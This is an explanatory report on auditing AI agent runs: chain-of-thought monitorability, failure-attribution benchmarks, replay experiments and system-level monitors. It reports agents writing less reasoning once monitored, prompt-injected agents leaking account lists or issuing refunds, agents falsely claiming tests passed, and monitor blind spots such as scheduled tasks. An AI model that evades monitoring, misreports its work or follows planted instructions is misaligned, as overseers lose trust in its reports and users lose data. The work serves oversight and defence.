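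The researchers found different causes for the two abilities. The ability to do tasks without written reasoning rose as base models got better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also raised it. Control over the reasoning text could rise with reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models. From these findings, the researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

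The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before reading it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. If it improves to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Developers work hard to lower this number because it goes with better performance almost everywhere. If it also goes with more silent reasoning, the loss of monitorability comes from ordinary progress, and no developer has to do anything reckless to cause it.

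draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence for this link and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times before writing anything. In the simplified calculation above, looping 100 layers four times would allow 400 dependent steps in one pass. The task with 1,000 steps would then need only three passes, with as few as two intermediate results in writing.

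Safety researchers had already noticed in September that Astra reasons less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report such changes. That paper also named new architectures as a threat to monitorability.

What a model writes can also depend on whether it expects a reader. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. In 96% of its runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Reasoning text from laboratory experiments may therefore differ from what the same model writes in ordinary use. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported in September that Astra was better than its predecessors at avoiding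 monitoring.

### Reasons to keep reading the text

Reasoning text still has some use as evidence. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, wrote in October that recent incidents had left a great deal of evidence in reasoning text and logs. Rein works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and thinks current systems are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. However, the evidence from incidents is biased, because people are more likely to discover incidents that leave evidence.

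Developers may also be able to restore some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning text that is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the reasoning text, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty in bits. If two outputs are equally likely before someone reads the text, the uncertainty is one bit. If the text makes clear which one will follow, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the text carries one bit of information about the output.

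The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. The team tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for instance because of earlier training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict.

This helps monitors, but it would help an auditor less, because a text can predict an action perfectly and still give the wrong reason for it. If the agent at step 4 had written "This is a routine upgrade, so I'll run the script", anyone could have predicted the command, even if its real cause had been the false statement on the changelog page.

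### From stated reasons to tool calls

Tool use gives an auditor a separate record of what the agent did next, which a multiple-choice test doesn't provide. The auditor can compare the stated plan with the tool call that follows. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes this kind of consistency from both faithfulness and its own two scores, since a model might plan a safe response and then produce a harmful one.

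A mismatch between the written reasoning and the agent's actions shows that the text is not a reliable record of what the agent did. A match is less informative because the stated reason may still not be the real one.

Agents sometimes give a reason that fits the rest of the record very closely. Korbak and colleagues mention agents that followed instructions an attacker had planted and wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. In such a case, the auditor can find the instruction in an earlier tool result, the reason in the text and the transfer in the next call. One explanation fits all three, and few others would account for the agent writing that reason. The auditor could still test it by replaying the run without the instruction.

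Most decisions are less clear, because the context contains several sources that could have led to the same tool call. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's choice depends on where information came from. In its running example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The context includes a result from a trusted directory, an out-of-date memory and an untrusted note that names other recipients. An email sent to the right address doesn't show whether the old memory or the note also influenced the choice.

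The study tests models on 450 new or adapted tasks, each with eight removable pieces of context, by asking for the next tool call. The main experiment adds one sentence and varies only that sentence's label, which marks the source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. In some versions the sentence supports the correct tool or argument, and in others it points to a different one.

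Across five models with downloadable weights, changing the sentence's label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases where the sentence competed with the correct answer and 1.7% of cases where it supported the correct answer. When the label on a competing sentence changed from trusted to untrusted, more choices went from wrong to correct (4.0%) than from correct to wrong (1.2%).

The error rates show that the models discounted untrusted information without ignoring it:

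| Context | Share of wrong choices |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 6.7% |
| Competing sentence, labelled untrusted | 9.5% |
| Competing sentence, labelled trusted | 12.2% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely between models. The label on a competing sentence changed 0.8% of choices for Qwen3-4B and 15% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so an auditor can't apply one model's rate to another.

Liao and colleagues also found that a sentence could influence a model without changing its action. They scored how strongly the model favoured the correct choice by adding up the log-odds of the tokens in that choice. A competing sentence lowered this score by about 1.1 on average when it was labelled untrusted and by about 2.1 when it was labelled trusted. For a single-token choice, a drop of 1.1 would reduce odds of nine to one in favour of the correct answer to three to one. The model would usually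 still choose correctly, and the transcript would not show that the untrusted sentence had raised the chance of a wrong choice from 10% to 25%.

A further experiment tested what the models would rely on when evidence was removed. In one task, the current user has authorised two bags for a flight, while an old stored preference calls for four. With the full context, Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the current authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference.

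The model followed that exact pattern in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. It was right at first, wrong after losing one piece of valid evidence, and right again once the unauthorised material was removed too. The pattern is rare, but it shows a problem with defining "used" information as information without which the agent would have acted differently. With the full context, deleting the old preference might well have changed nothing, so by that definition the agent wasn't using it, even though the preference could still determine the choice once better evidence was removed.

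In a long run, the server can clear old tool results. If it clears a directory lookup but leaves an outdated note in the agent's memory, the note may determine a choice that it had no visible effect on earlier. An auditor testing whether a decision depended on a piece of information therefore has to use the context as it stood when the agent made the decision.

The tasks deliberately mix good and bad sources, so the rates do not estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The source labels were plain text in the prompt, whereas a real agent gets a web page through one tool and a database record through another. The experiment measured choices and scores, so it provides evidence about what information the models used, but not about whether they would have stated it.

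### What silence is worth

Reasoning text is strong evidence of what an agent stated, provided that the auditor has the original and not another model's summary. It can also be evidence of what the agent had seen. If the text repeats an unusual file name or an exact error message, the agent almost certainly got it from its context. A common fact is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned it in training. Some claims, like the passing tests at step 6, are invented and don't come from anything the agent saw.

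When judging "used", an auditor can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test. An admission deserves more weight than a routine justification. If the agent had written at step 6 that the script deleted the folder and that the user didn't need to know, the auditor could rule out that it had overlooked the deletion. The sentence it actually wrote at step 4 is weaker evidence because a model might write something like it before any command.

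An omission is much harder to interpret, and the hint experiments make it possible to say roughly how much harder. Let m be the probability that a model mentions a piece of information when it has used it. Assume for simplicity that it never mentions information it hasn't used. When the auditor finds no mention, the odds that the model used the information change as follows:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − m)

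Suppose the auditor starts with even odds. The result depends heavily on m:

| Probability of a mention when used | Probability of use, given no mention |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints) | 43% |
| 39% (R1 with hints) | 38% |
| 95% | 5% |

At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, a model's failure to mention a piece of information barely changes the estimated probability that the model used it. An omission would be informative only if the model mentioned nearly everything it used. Omissions are weaker evidence if the model also mentions information it hasn't used, and they are no evidence at all if it mentions used and unused information equally often.

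Nobody knows m for a particular agent on a given day. It is probably higher for information the agent needed in a long calculation than for a single line of script output, and the AISI and OpenAI findings suggest that it may be falling in the newest models. An auditor who reads only a summary of the reasoning will see even fewer mentions. If a model mentions a fact 25% of the time and the summary keeps four out of five mentions, the auditor will see the fact 20% of the time.

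The auditor of the seven-step run should therefore put little weight on the fact that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the deletion, because the agent could have either overlooked the line or concealed it.

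## Experiments on finding the step that caused an outcome

Researchers can't determine from the agent's reasoning text why it ran the script in the seven-step run. To look for the cause of an outcome, they can instead ask a person or a model to read the finished trace and identify the responsible step, or they can replay the run with one item removed or changed and see whether the outcome changes. Reading takes little enough work to be practical for thousands of runs. Replay takes more work and isn't always possible, but it tests a suspected cause directly.

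### Naming the responsible step from a finished trace

Zhang and colleagues set out the reading task in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents share one task. For each run, people labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, and the researchers compared models' answers with those labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models named the right agent in just over half of the runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy in identifying the decisive step at about 14%.

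Later methods have done better, but they still miss the right step in most traces. *AgenTracer* presents a small model trained for this task on labels made by replaying failed runs and deliberately injecting faults. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that searches along the dependencies between steps. It named the right step in 46.0% of Who&When's shorter traces, 8.7 points more than AgenTracer, and in 29.1% of the longer ones, 5.2 points more.

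The shorter traces average about ten model calls and the longer ones about 29, so length seems to matter a good deal, although the longer traces are also more complex. On the longer traces, FALAT was within five steps of the labeled step 53.4% of the time, but that window covers 11 steps, more than a third of a 29-step trace.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) found that newer general-purpose models still had low step accuracy on Who&When when prompted directly, and that larger models didn't consistently do better than smaller ones.

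*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces of web research and bug fixing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 11% for the type and location of errors. Length was again an obstacle, since some traces exceeded the models' context windows. To get around that limit, *SAFARI* has the model search the trace and read it in segments instead of loading all of it.

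### How far people agree

Accuracy figures depend on the quality of the labels used to calculate them. Deshpande and colleagues checked annotator agreement on a separate set of 63 traces and describe it as high. Chen, Wang and colleagues give figures for their benchmark, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed traces from three agent systems. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the component responsible for the failure and 0.64 for the step. The expert annotators then settled the doubtful cases together, so some of the steps labelled as the cause were decided through discussion.

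Which step gets blamed depends on how the decisive step is defined. TraceElephant defines it as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component had the job of catching the mistake, the blame moves to the step where it failed to do so. For example, if the seven-step run had included a reviewer that approved every command, the decisive step would be the reviewer's approval, not the agent's decision at step 4. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the assumption of a single right answer and collects labels from several perspectives.

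The best reading method on TraceElephant identified the right component in 65.9% of traces and the right step in 30.3% when the reader knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, which auditors usually lack, accuracy fell to 59.1% for components and 26.1% for steps.

TraceElephant also provides evidence for keeping the full context. When the researchers removed each component's inputs and left only the outputs and general information about the system, step accuracy dropped from 30% to 19%. They also judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which has only outputs, can't be reliably attributed from the log.

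Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One. Step accuracy there was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a trace, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last third. An early planning error may have no visible result until much later, while a late one often occurs close to the failure it causes.

### High scores and shortcuts

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed the first part of each successful run exactly, injected one error and let the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. Scores on these runs are far higher. *RecordRoute* (2026), a method that learns from labelled failures, scored 88.5% for identifying the step and 63.7% for identifying the agent, step and type of failure together.

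| Benchmark | Size | Source of the right answer | Result for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Human labels | FALAT: 46.0% on shorter traces, 29.1% on longer ones |
| TRAIL | 148 traces, 841 errors | Four annotators | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 11% for type and location |
| TraceElephant | 220 failed runs | Expert labels, with doubtful cases settled jointly | 30.3% from reading alone |
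| Who&When Pro | 12,326 failed runs | One injected error per run | RecordRoute: 88.5% |

An injected error may differ in style from the text around it, and a trained model can learn to detect that difference without tracing how the error led to the failure, so the last row doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identified such cues in Who&When Pro. An agent's own mistake, such as believing a false changelog, wouldn't have the same cues.

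Another shortcut is to guess from a step's position. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Naagarajan and Streif, which found that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on the test sets they examined. The accuracy of this strategy fell to near chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step.

Even a careful reader finds only what accompanies failure, which may not be what causes it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give an example from a collection of attacks on agents in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. The malicious content had reached the agent in a response from an online service in 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the kind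 of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found no reliable difference between service responses and local files.

### Removing one item and replaying the run

Like Hu and colleagues' measure of a party's contribution to a harm, the effect of an item in the context is a difference between two probabilities, which replay can estimate:

effect = P(action | item present) − P(action | item removed)

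In the seven-step run, the item is the false sentence on the changelog page and the action is running the script that deletes the folder. The auditor uses a sandbox to restore the project and the agent's context to their state just after step 3. The model then continues 20 times from the original page and 20 times from a page without the false sentence. If the agent deletes the folder in 18 of the 20 replays with the sentence and 3 of the 20 without it, the effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.

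With so few replays, chance could account for part of the difference. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( 0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20 ) ≈ 0.20

so the effect is probably between 0.55 and 0.95. A hundred replays of each version would narrow the margin to about 0.09, but even the smaller experiment is enough to conclude that the agent used the false sentence. It also supports the reason the agent gave at step 4.

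The 0.75 figure describes what the agent tends to do from that point, but the user lost a folder in one particular run. Estimating whether the sentence caused that deletion requires assuming that the sentence never makes the agent less likely to delete the folder. Under that assumption, of every 18 deletions with the sentence present, 3 would have happened without it and 15 would not, so the probability that the original deletion depended on the sentence is about 83%.

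Removing a sentence also shortens the page. To rule out an effect of length alone, the auditor can add a third set of replays in which a harmless sentence of the same length replaces the false one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a placebo.

The auditor in this example already suspected a cause. When there is no suspected cause, Shah's method resamples the agent's decision at each step in turn, without changing the context, and lets the run continue several times. Resampling an early decision also resamples all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The outcome is fixed by the time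 the agent calls the refund tool, so the method identifies the step just before it, the decision to refund.

Testing many steps or items increases the risk of false findings. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant items, each with a 95% interval, should expect about one of them to look like a cause.

### What replay experiments have found

Canale and Soulis used replay to grade models that read failed runs. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock, and collected 62 runs that failed consistently. Thirteen recent models read each failed run and chose a step and a replacement action. Software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. For comparison, it also restarted from the same point with the agent's original action. A model's score was the success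 rate with its replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

The comparison matters because agents often recover by chance. When the software restarted runs at a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a comparison, some of these chance successes would count as evidence that the step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026), for instance, treats a step as responsible if any one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. If each attempt had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, three attempts would make a step that did not cause the failure look responsible 62% of the time.

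Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. Always choosing the last step was a poor strategy here, as GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last.

Choosing the same step as other models was a different skill from repairing the run. On average, two models chose the same step in 62% of cases. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular with the other models in 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but its repair score of 42.9 points was in the middle of the group.

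In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five, compared with none after the original action. One model changed a refund at step 42, which cut the successes from three in five to none. Correcting either step 34 or step 43 alone could make the run succeed, so a benchmark that accepted only one of them would mark a useful diagnosis as wrong.

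On TraceElephant, letting a model test its candidate steps by re-running the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more traces out of 220. The gain may have been small because this replay could test only steps the model had already proposed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several other experiments that changed an agent's history, or what it found on disk, and measured what it did next. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning to a message from the user, a tool or memory, and models explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If this carries over to the seven-step run, the agent may have become less likely to correct the false statement once it had repeated it at step 4. *The Memory Curse* (2026) replaced most of an 80-round record of a cooperation game with invented cooperative rounds,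 and one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Weaker models changed less.

*ChainSWE* (2026) varied the files instead of the history. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the project, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. An auditor who reads only the context could miss a cause with an effect this large.

### Where replay fails

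Replay gives a misleading answer when two sources would each have been enough. Suppose that the agent in the seven-step run also had a note in its memory that the old folder was safe to delete. Twenty replays of each version might give these results:

| Context | Deletions in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| Page and note | 18 |
| Page without note | 18 |
| Note without page | 18 |
| Neither | 3 |

Removing either the page's sentence or the note alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 0.75. An auditor who removed them only one at a time would wrongly clear both.

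The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, handles such cases by averaging an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. Here each source adds 0.75 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 0.375. Shah tested the method on an artificial run with the reverse structure, in which the failure required two mistakes together. The true total was 0.91, and the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two mistakes and almost nothing to an irrelevant step. The number of combinations of present and absent items grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten items, so Shah's tool samples them. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the run makes half the credit the right amount for either source.

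An edit can also put the agent in a situation that could never have arisen. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the line about the deletion affected the final report, and removes that line from the output of step 5. The folder is still missing from the disk, so the agent may hit an error that it can't explain from its edited history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against pairing a repaired history with a damaged environment. Restarting before the script ran would avoid the mismatch, but the auditor would then be measuring the combined effect of the deletion and the line reporting it.

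Restoring the environment is itself difficult. The changelog and the project may have changed since the run, so the auditor needs saved copies of both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even an apparently perfect copy can be incomplete. They saved the state of a test environment in which tools failed at random, restored it several times, and compared the results with the continuation of the original run. They used a fixed policy instead of a language model, so any difference came from the environment.

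The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the fault, as would checking only the final outcome, which was the same every time.

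Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. They found no such figure in the replay studies they examined. If the agent in the seven-step run deleted the folder in only 2 of 20 unedited replays, either the original deletion was a fluke or the restored state lacks something that influenced the agent.

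Side effects make faithful replay risky as well as difficult. The script ran in 21 of the 40 replays in the example, and each time it would have tried to contact the outside server. Blocking the connection protects others but may change what the script does next. Shah demonstrates the method on simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

Hosted models can also give different answers to identical requests, even at the lowest randomness setting, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together. Shah therefore measures how often a replay reproduces the original action. Repeating the replay can account for this variation, but it doesn't help if the provider has retired the model. The model's successor may respond quite differently to the false sentence, and replaying the run on it would test a different agent from the one being audited.

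Even a flawless replay can identify only a cause of an outcome, not who is to blame for it. In the seven-step run, the false sentence had an effect of 0.75, but whoever wrote the page may have made an honest mistake about a project they had never seen. The operator may have given the agent permission to delete folders without asking. Reading the script first or asking the user might also have prevented the deletion, and a replay with either step added could show a large effect too. Canale and Soulis similarly note that an effective intervention scores well under their method even if the original mistake was somewhere else. Choosing among these causes requires a judgment about who had a duty to do what, which replays can't provide.

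### Tools for reading traces at scale

An auditor can replay only a few decisions in a long run and has to find them first. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, released in October, that turns a transcript into a timeline. Conventional software extracts recorded facts such as compactions, messages from the human operator and token counts. Language models then label what the agent was doing at each turn, using categories the reviewer defined beforehand. The reviewer can trace any label back to the passage it came from.

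Their demonstration used a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 researched and wrote a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to 79 sub-agents, and together they generated about 13 million tokens. On the timeline, most of that effort went into drafting and reviewing the manuscript, and only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues say the agent may have done little of this kind of thinking, or the labelling may have missed it because each output could have only one label.

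Pilditch and colleagues tested whether the labels were repeatable. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times, and all five labels matched for 81.7% of outputs with one set of categories and 82.1% with another. But consistent labels can still be wrong, as they could be if a model always picked the last step as the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 had also done the work it was labelling, so it could miss the same errors in both roles. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that they would need independent human labels to calculate error rates.

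A prototype feature found 922 occasions when one agent session read a file that another had written. It classified the purpose of the read as unclear in 558 cases (61%).

Transluce, a research organisation, offers a more exploratory tool called Docent, which uses language models to help people search and question large sets of transcripts. *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, the post that introduced it, reports that GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task. A reviewer can confirm a finding like this by opening the transcript. Such examples are good evidence that Docent finds things people would otherwise overlook, but they can't show how many strange episodes it misses or how often it misreads ordinary ones.

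The benchmarks give some idea of how often automated readers err on their hardest task, finding the step that caused a failure. On TraceElephant, the best reading method named the wrong step about 70% of the time. Broad labels such as "debugging" should be easier to get right. Newer models still vary between readings. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them.

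Reviewers can measure an automated reader's error rate on their own material by comparing its labels with human labels in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the software on which Transect is built. This is most important for rare behaviour. Suppose 10 steps out of 1,000 contain a concealed mistake, and the reader correctly judges 95% of the steps with a mistake and 95% of those without. It will flag nine or ten of the real cases along with about 50 harmless steps, so roughly five out of every six flags will be false.

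## Measuring the side effects of code execution and web access

The auditor has to know what a script did before replay can help explain why the agent ran it. In the seven-step run, the transcript has one tool call for the migration script, one line of output about the deletion and nothing about the network request. The auditor has to get the other details of what the script did from records outside the transcript.

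A tool call that runs a script starts a process, which is a running program. That process can start others, and each can read, change or delete files and open network connections. The harness usually collects only the text that the programs print and returns it as the tool result. A script that deletes a thousand files may print one word or nothing. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes showing reviewers a command's effects after a trial run. It reports that a typical action produced tens of kilobytes of system records, most of them routine, and that the report on one command listed 353 facts about files and three processes.

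A command, like its output, may reveal little about its side effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a project containing a malicious component. The build command looks ordinary, but the component's script reads the user's private login key and changes the user's settings. The same team collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. People are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

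### The agent's report and the harness log

The harness log is far more complete than the agent's closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in more than 5,000 developer sessions with coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median closing message made four claims. On average, the closing message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

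A short report has to leave out most actions, so omissions are less worrying than claims with no matching action in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through test files. Another reported sending its changes to a remote server, but no command in its log did so. The study doesn't establish how common such claims are, because the model that checked them often disagreed with a human coder. It did find that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log.

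The harness log records the command and the output but not what happened in between. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a temporary file, which an unrelated program then read. Langfuse, a tool that records an application's model and tool calls, logged the agent's steps but none of these file events. A monitor in the operating system captured the whole chain in all 30 runs on each setup. Cui and colleagues designed the task to produce events that this kind of log misses, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters.

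### Watching the operating system

A program must use system calls, which are requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A monitor that records these calls can capture an action regardless of which program performs it.

The simplest monitors check at intervals which processes are running instead of recording system calls, so they miss any process that starts and finishes between two checks. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tested such a monitor on processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It caught 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 when it checked every 500. The monitor, which also watched for file changes, added 62% to 409% to the running time of three file-heavy test programs.

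Recording every system call captures activity that happens between checks, but passing each event from the kernel to a separate program takes time. Many recent monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. These programs can discard irrelevant events immediately and pass on only the rest.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record both an agent's conversation with its model and the agent's effects on the computer. It captures the conversation by attaching to the library that encrypts network traffic, reading outgoing messages just before encryption and incoming ones just after decryption. To capture the effects, it records new processes, opened files and network connections, but only for the agent and the processes descended from it.

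AgentSight then links the two streams using three clues:

- Ancestry: the agent started the process, directly or through other processes.
- Time: the event came shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Content: a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in a system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether anything in it looks suspicious.

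In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page. Hidden text on the page led the agent to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them into 37, which ran from fetching the page to sending the file. The second model identified these actions as inconsistent with the task.

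AgentSight added 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% to the time for three tasks, each run three times with and without it. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured increases of 1.7% to 4.5% on similar tasks. In the same tests, a stripped-down version of their own monitor appeared to make one task 0.1% faster, so differences this small may be noise.

Reading decrypted traffic doesn't reveal reasoning text that the provider withholds. AgentSight also misses effects that occur outside the agent's process and its descendants. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs a script and an hourly task to run it. An hour later, the computer's scheduler runs the script, which connects to an attacker's server. AgentSight misses this connection because the scheduler isn't descended from the agent, which may have finished well before then.

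Their monitor, AgentLoupe, handles this by labeling each file the agent writes with the model conversation it came from. A program that later opens the file gets the same label. In their test, this linked the delayed connection to the conversation in which the agent had written the script. AgentLoupe increased running times by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often its links are wrong or missing.

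Cui and colleagues' Agent-Warden, the monitor compared with Langfuse, also labels files, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't cover network connections or some faster ways of accessing files, and its file labels disappear when the computer restarts.

### Networks, files and outside services

A network proxy is a server that relays an agent's traffic to the outside world. It can record the time, destination and size of each connection, even if the agent's computer is compromised. For encrypted traffic, the record often includes the site's name but not the page or the data. The operator can set up the computer to let the proxy decrypt traffic, though this doesn't work with some programs. The operator also has to block connections that bypass the proxy. Zheng and colleagues considered a proxy less efficient than reading messages on the agent's computer, but they didn't measure the difference.

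None of these local monitors can observe work done on someone else's machine. If the model's provider runs a web search on its own servers, the operator's proxy records only a connection to the provider. Wong and Chen point out that for any tool hosted elsewhere, local records can establish that the agent called it, but not what the tool then did.

Comparing file snapshots from before and after a command can reveal a deletion even if nothing recorded the process responsible. It can also reveal unrequested changes that a check of the finished task would miss. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents created unrequested files in up to 10.33% of coding cases.

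Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the version-tracking system many developers already use, doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and that an agent can delete its history. Their alternative, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after every command, so each change can be traced to a command. YoloFS read and wrote a large file at within 2% of normal speed. In a longer test, the only noticeable slowdown was an extra 3.5 seconds to save more than 100,000 files at the end.

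They also tested whether agents would respond to this information. In 11 tasks, an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. When YoloFS listed the changes after each command, the agent undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted it in three. In one of those three, it noted that a script had deleted the source folder but took this to be a normal part of the process, so even an accurate list of effects doesn't show whether anyone wanted them.

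Snapshots don't show what a program read or sent, and they miss files created and deleted between two snapshots. YoloFS records an attempt to read a file only when it blocks the attempt or asks the user for permission.

The service an agent acted on may have the best record of the effect. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent reports that a tool call failed, but a gateway logged the call as sent and the outside system logged it as received. The two logs would be persuasive evidence against the agent's report, especially if different organisations controlled them.

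| Layer | What it captures | What it misses | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Commands and their output | Effects that the program doesn't print | 8.3 ms per call for Aegis, which also signs entries |
| Regular checks of processes | Processes and connections that last long enough | Short-lived ones | 62–409% more running time |
| eBPF monitors | Processes, files and, in some tools, connections | Work on other machines; often, effects outside the agent's processes | 0.2–8.0% more running time |
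| Network proxy | Destinations, times and sizes | Encrypted content; the process responsible | Not measured in these studies |
| File snapshots | Lasting changes to files | Reads, network traffic and temporary files | Within 2% of normal speed for a large file |
| Outside service's log | Requests that reached the service | What happened on the agent's computer | Falls on the service |

### Matching events to tool calls

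A system event has a process number but no stated purpose, so an auditor has to match it to a transcript to find out why it happened. Transcripts don't include process numbers, and a wrong match can lead the auditor to blame one agent for another's actions.

Wong and Chen therefore use a cautious rule. For each command in the transcript, their software looks for processes that started within the next three seconds and fit the command. It links the command to a process only if exactly one fits, and labels the link as inferred. A version that always chose the closest process in time produced false links.

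The cautious rule still fails if the monitor misses the right process and catches a similar one. Suppose that two agents run the same program at almost the same time, and that the monitor has a 60% chance of catching each process, as it did for the short-lived ones above. These are the possible results for the first agent's command, if the two chances are independent:

| Processes caught | Probability | Result |
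|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | No link |
| Neither | 16% | No link |
| Only the right one | 24% | Correct link |
| Only the wrong one | 24% | False link |

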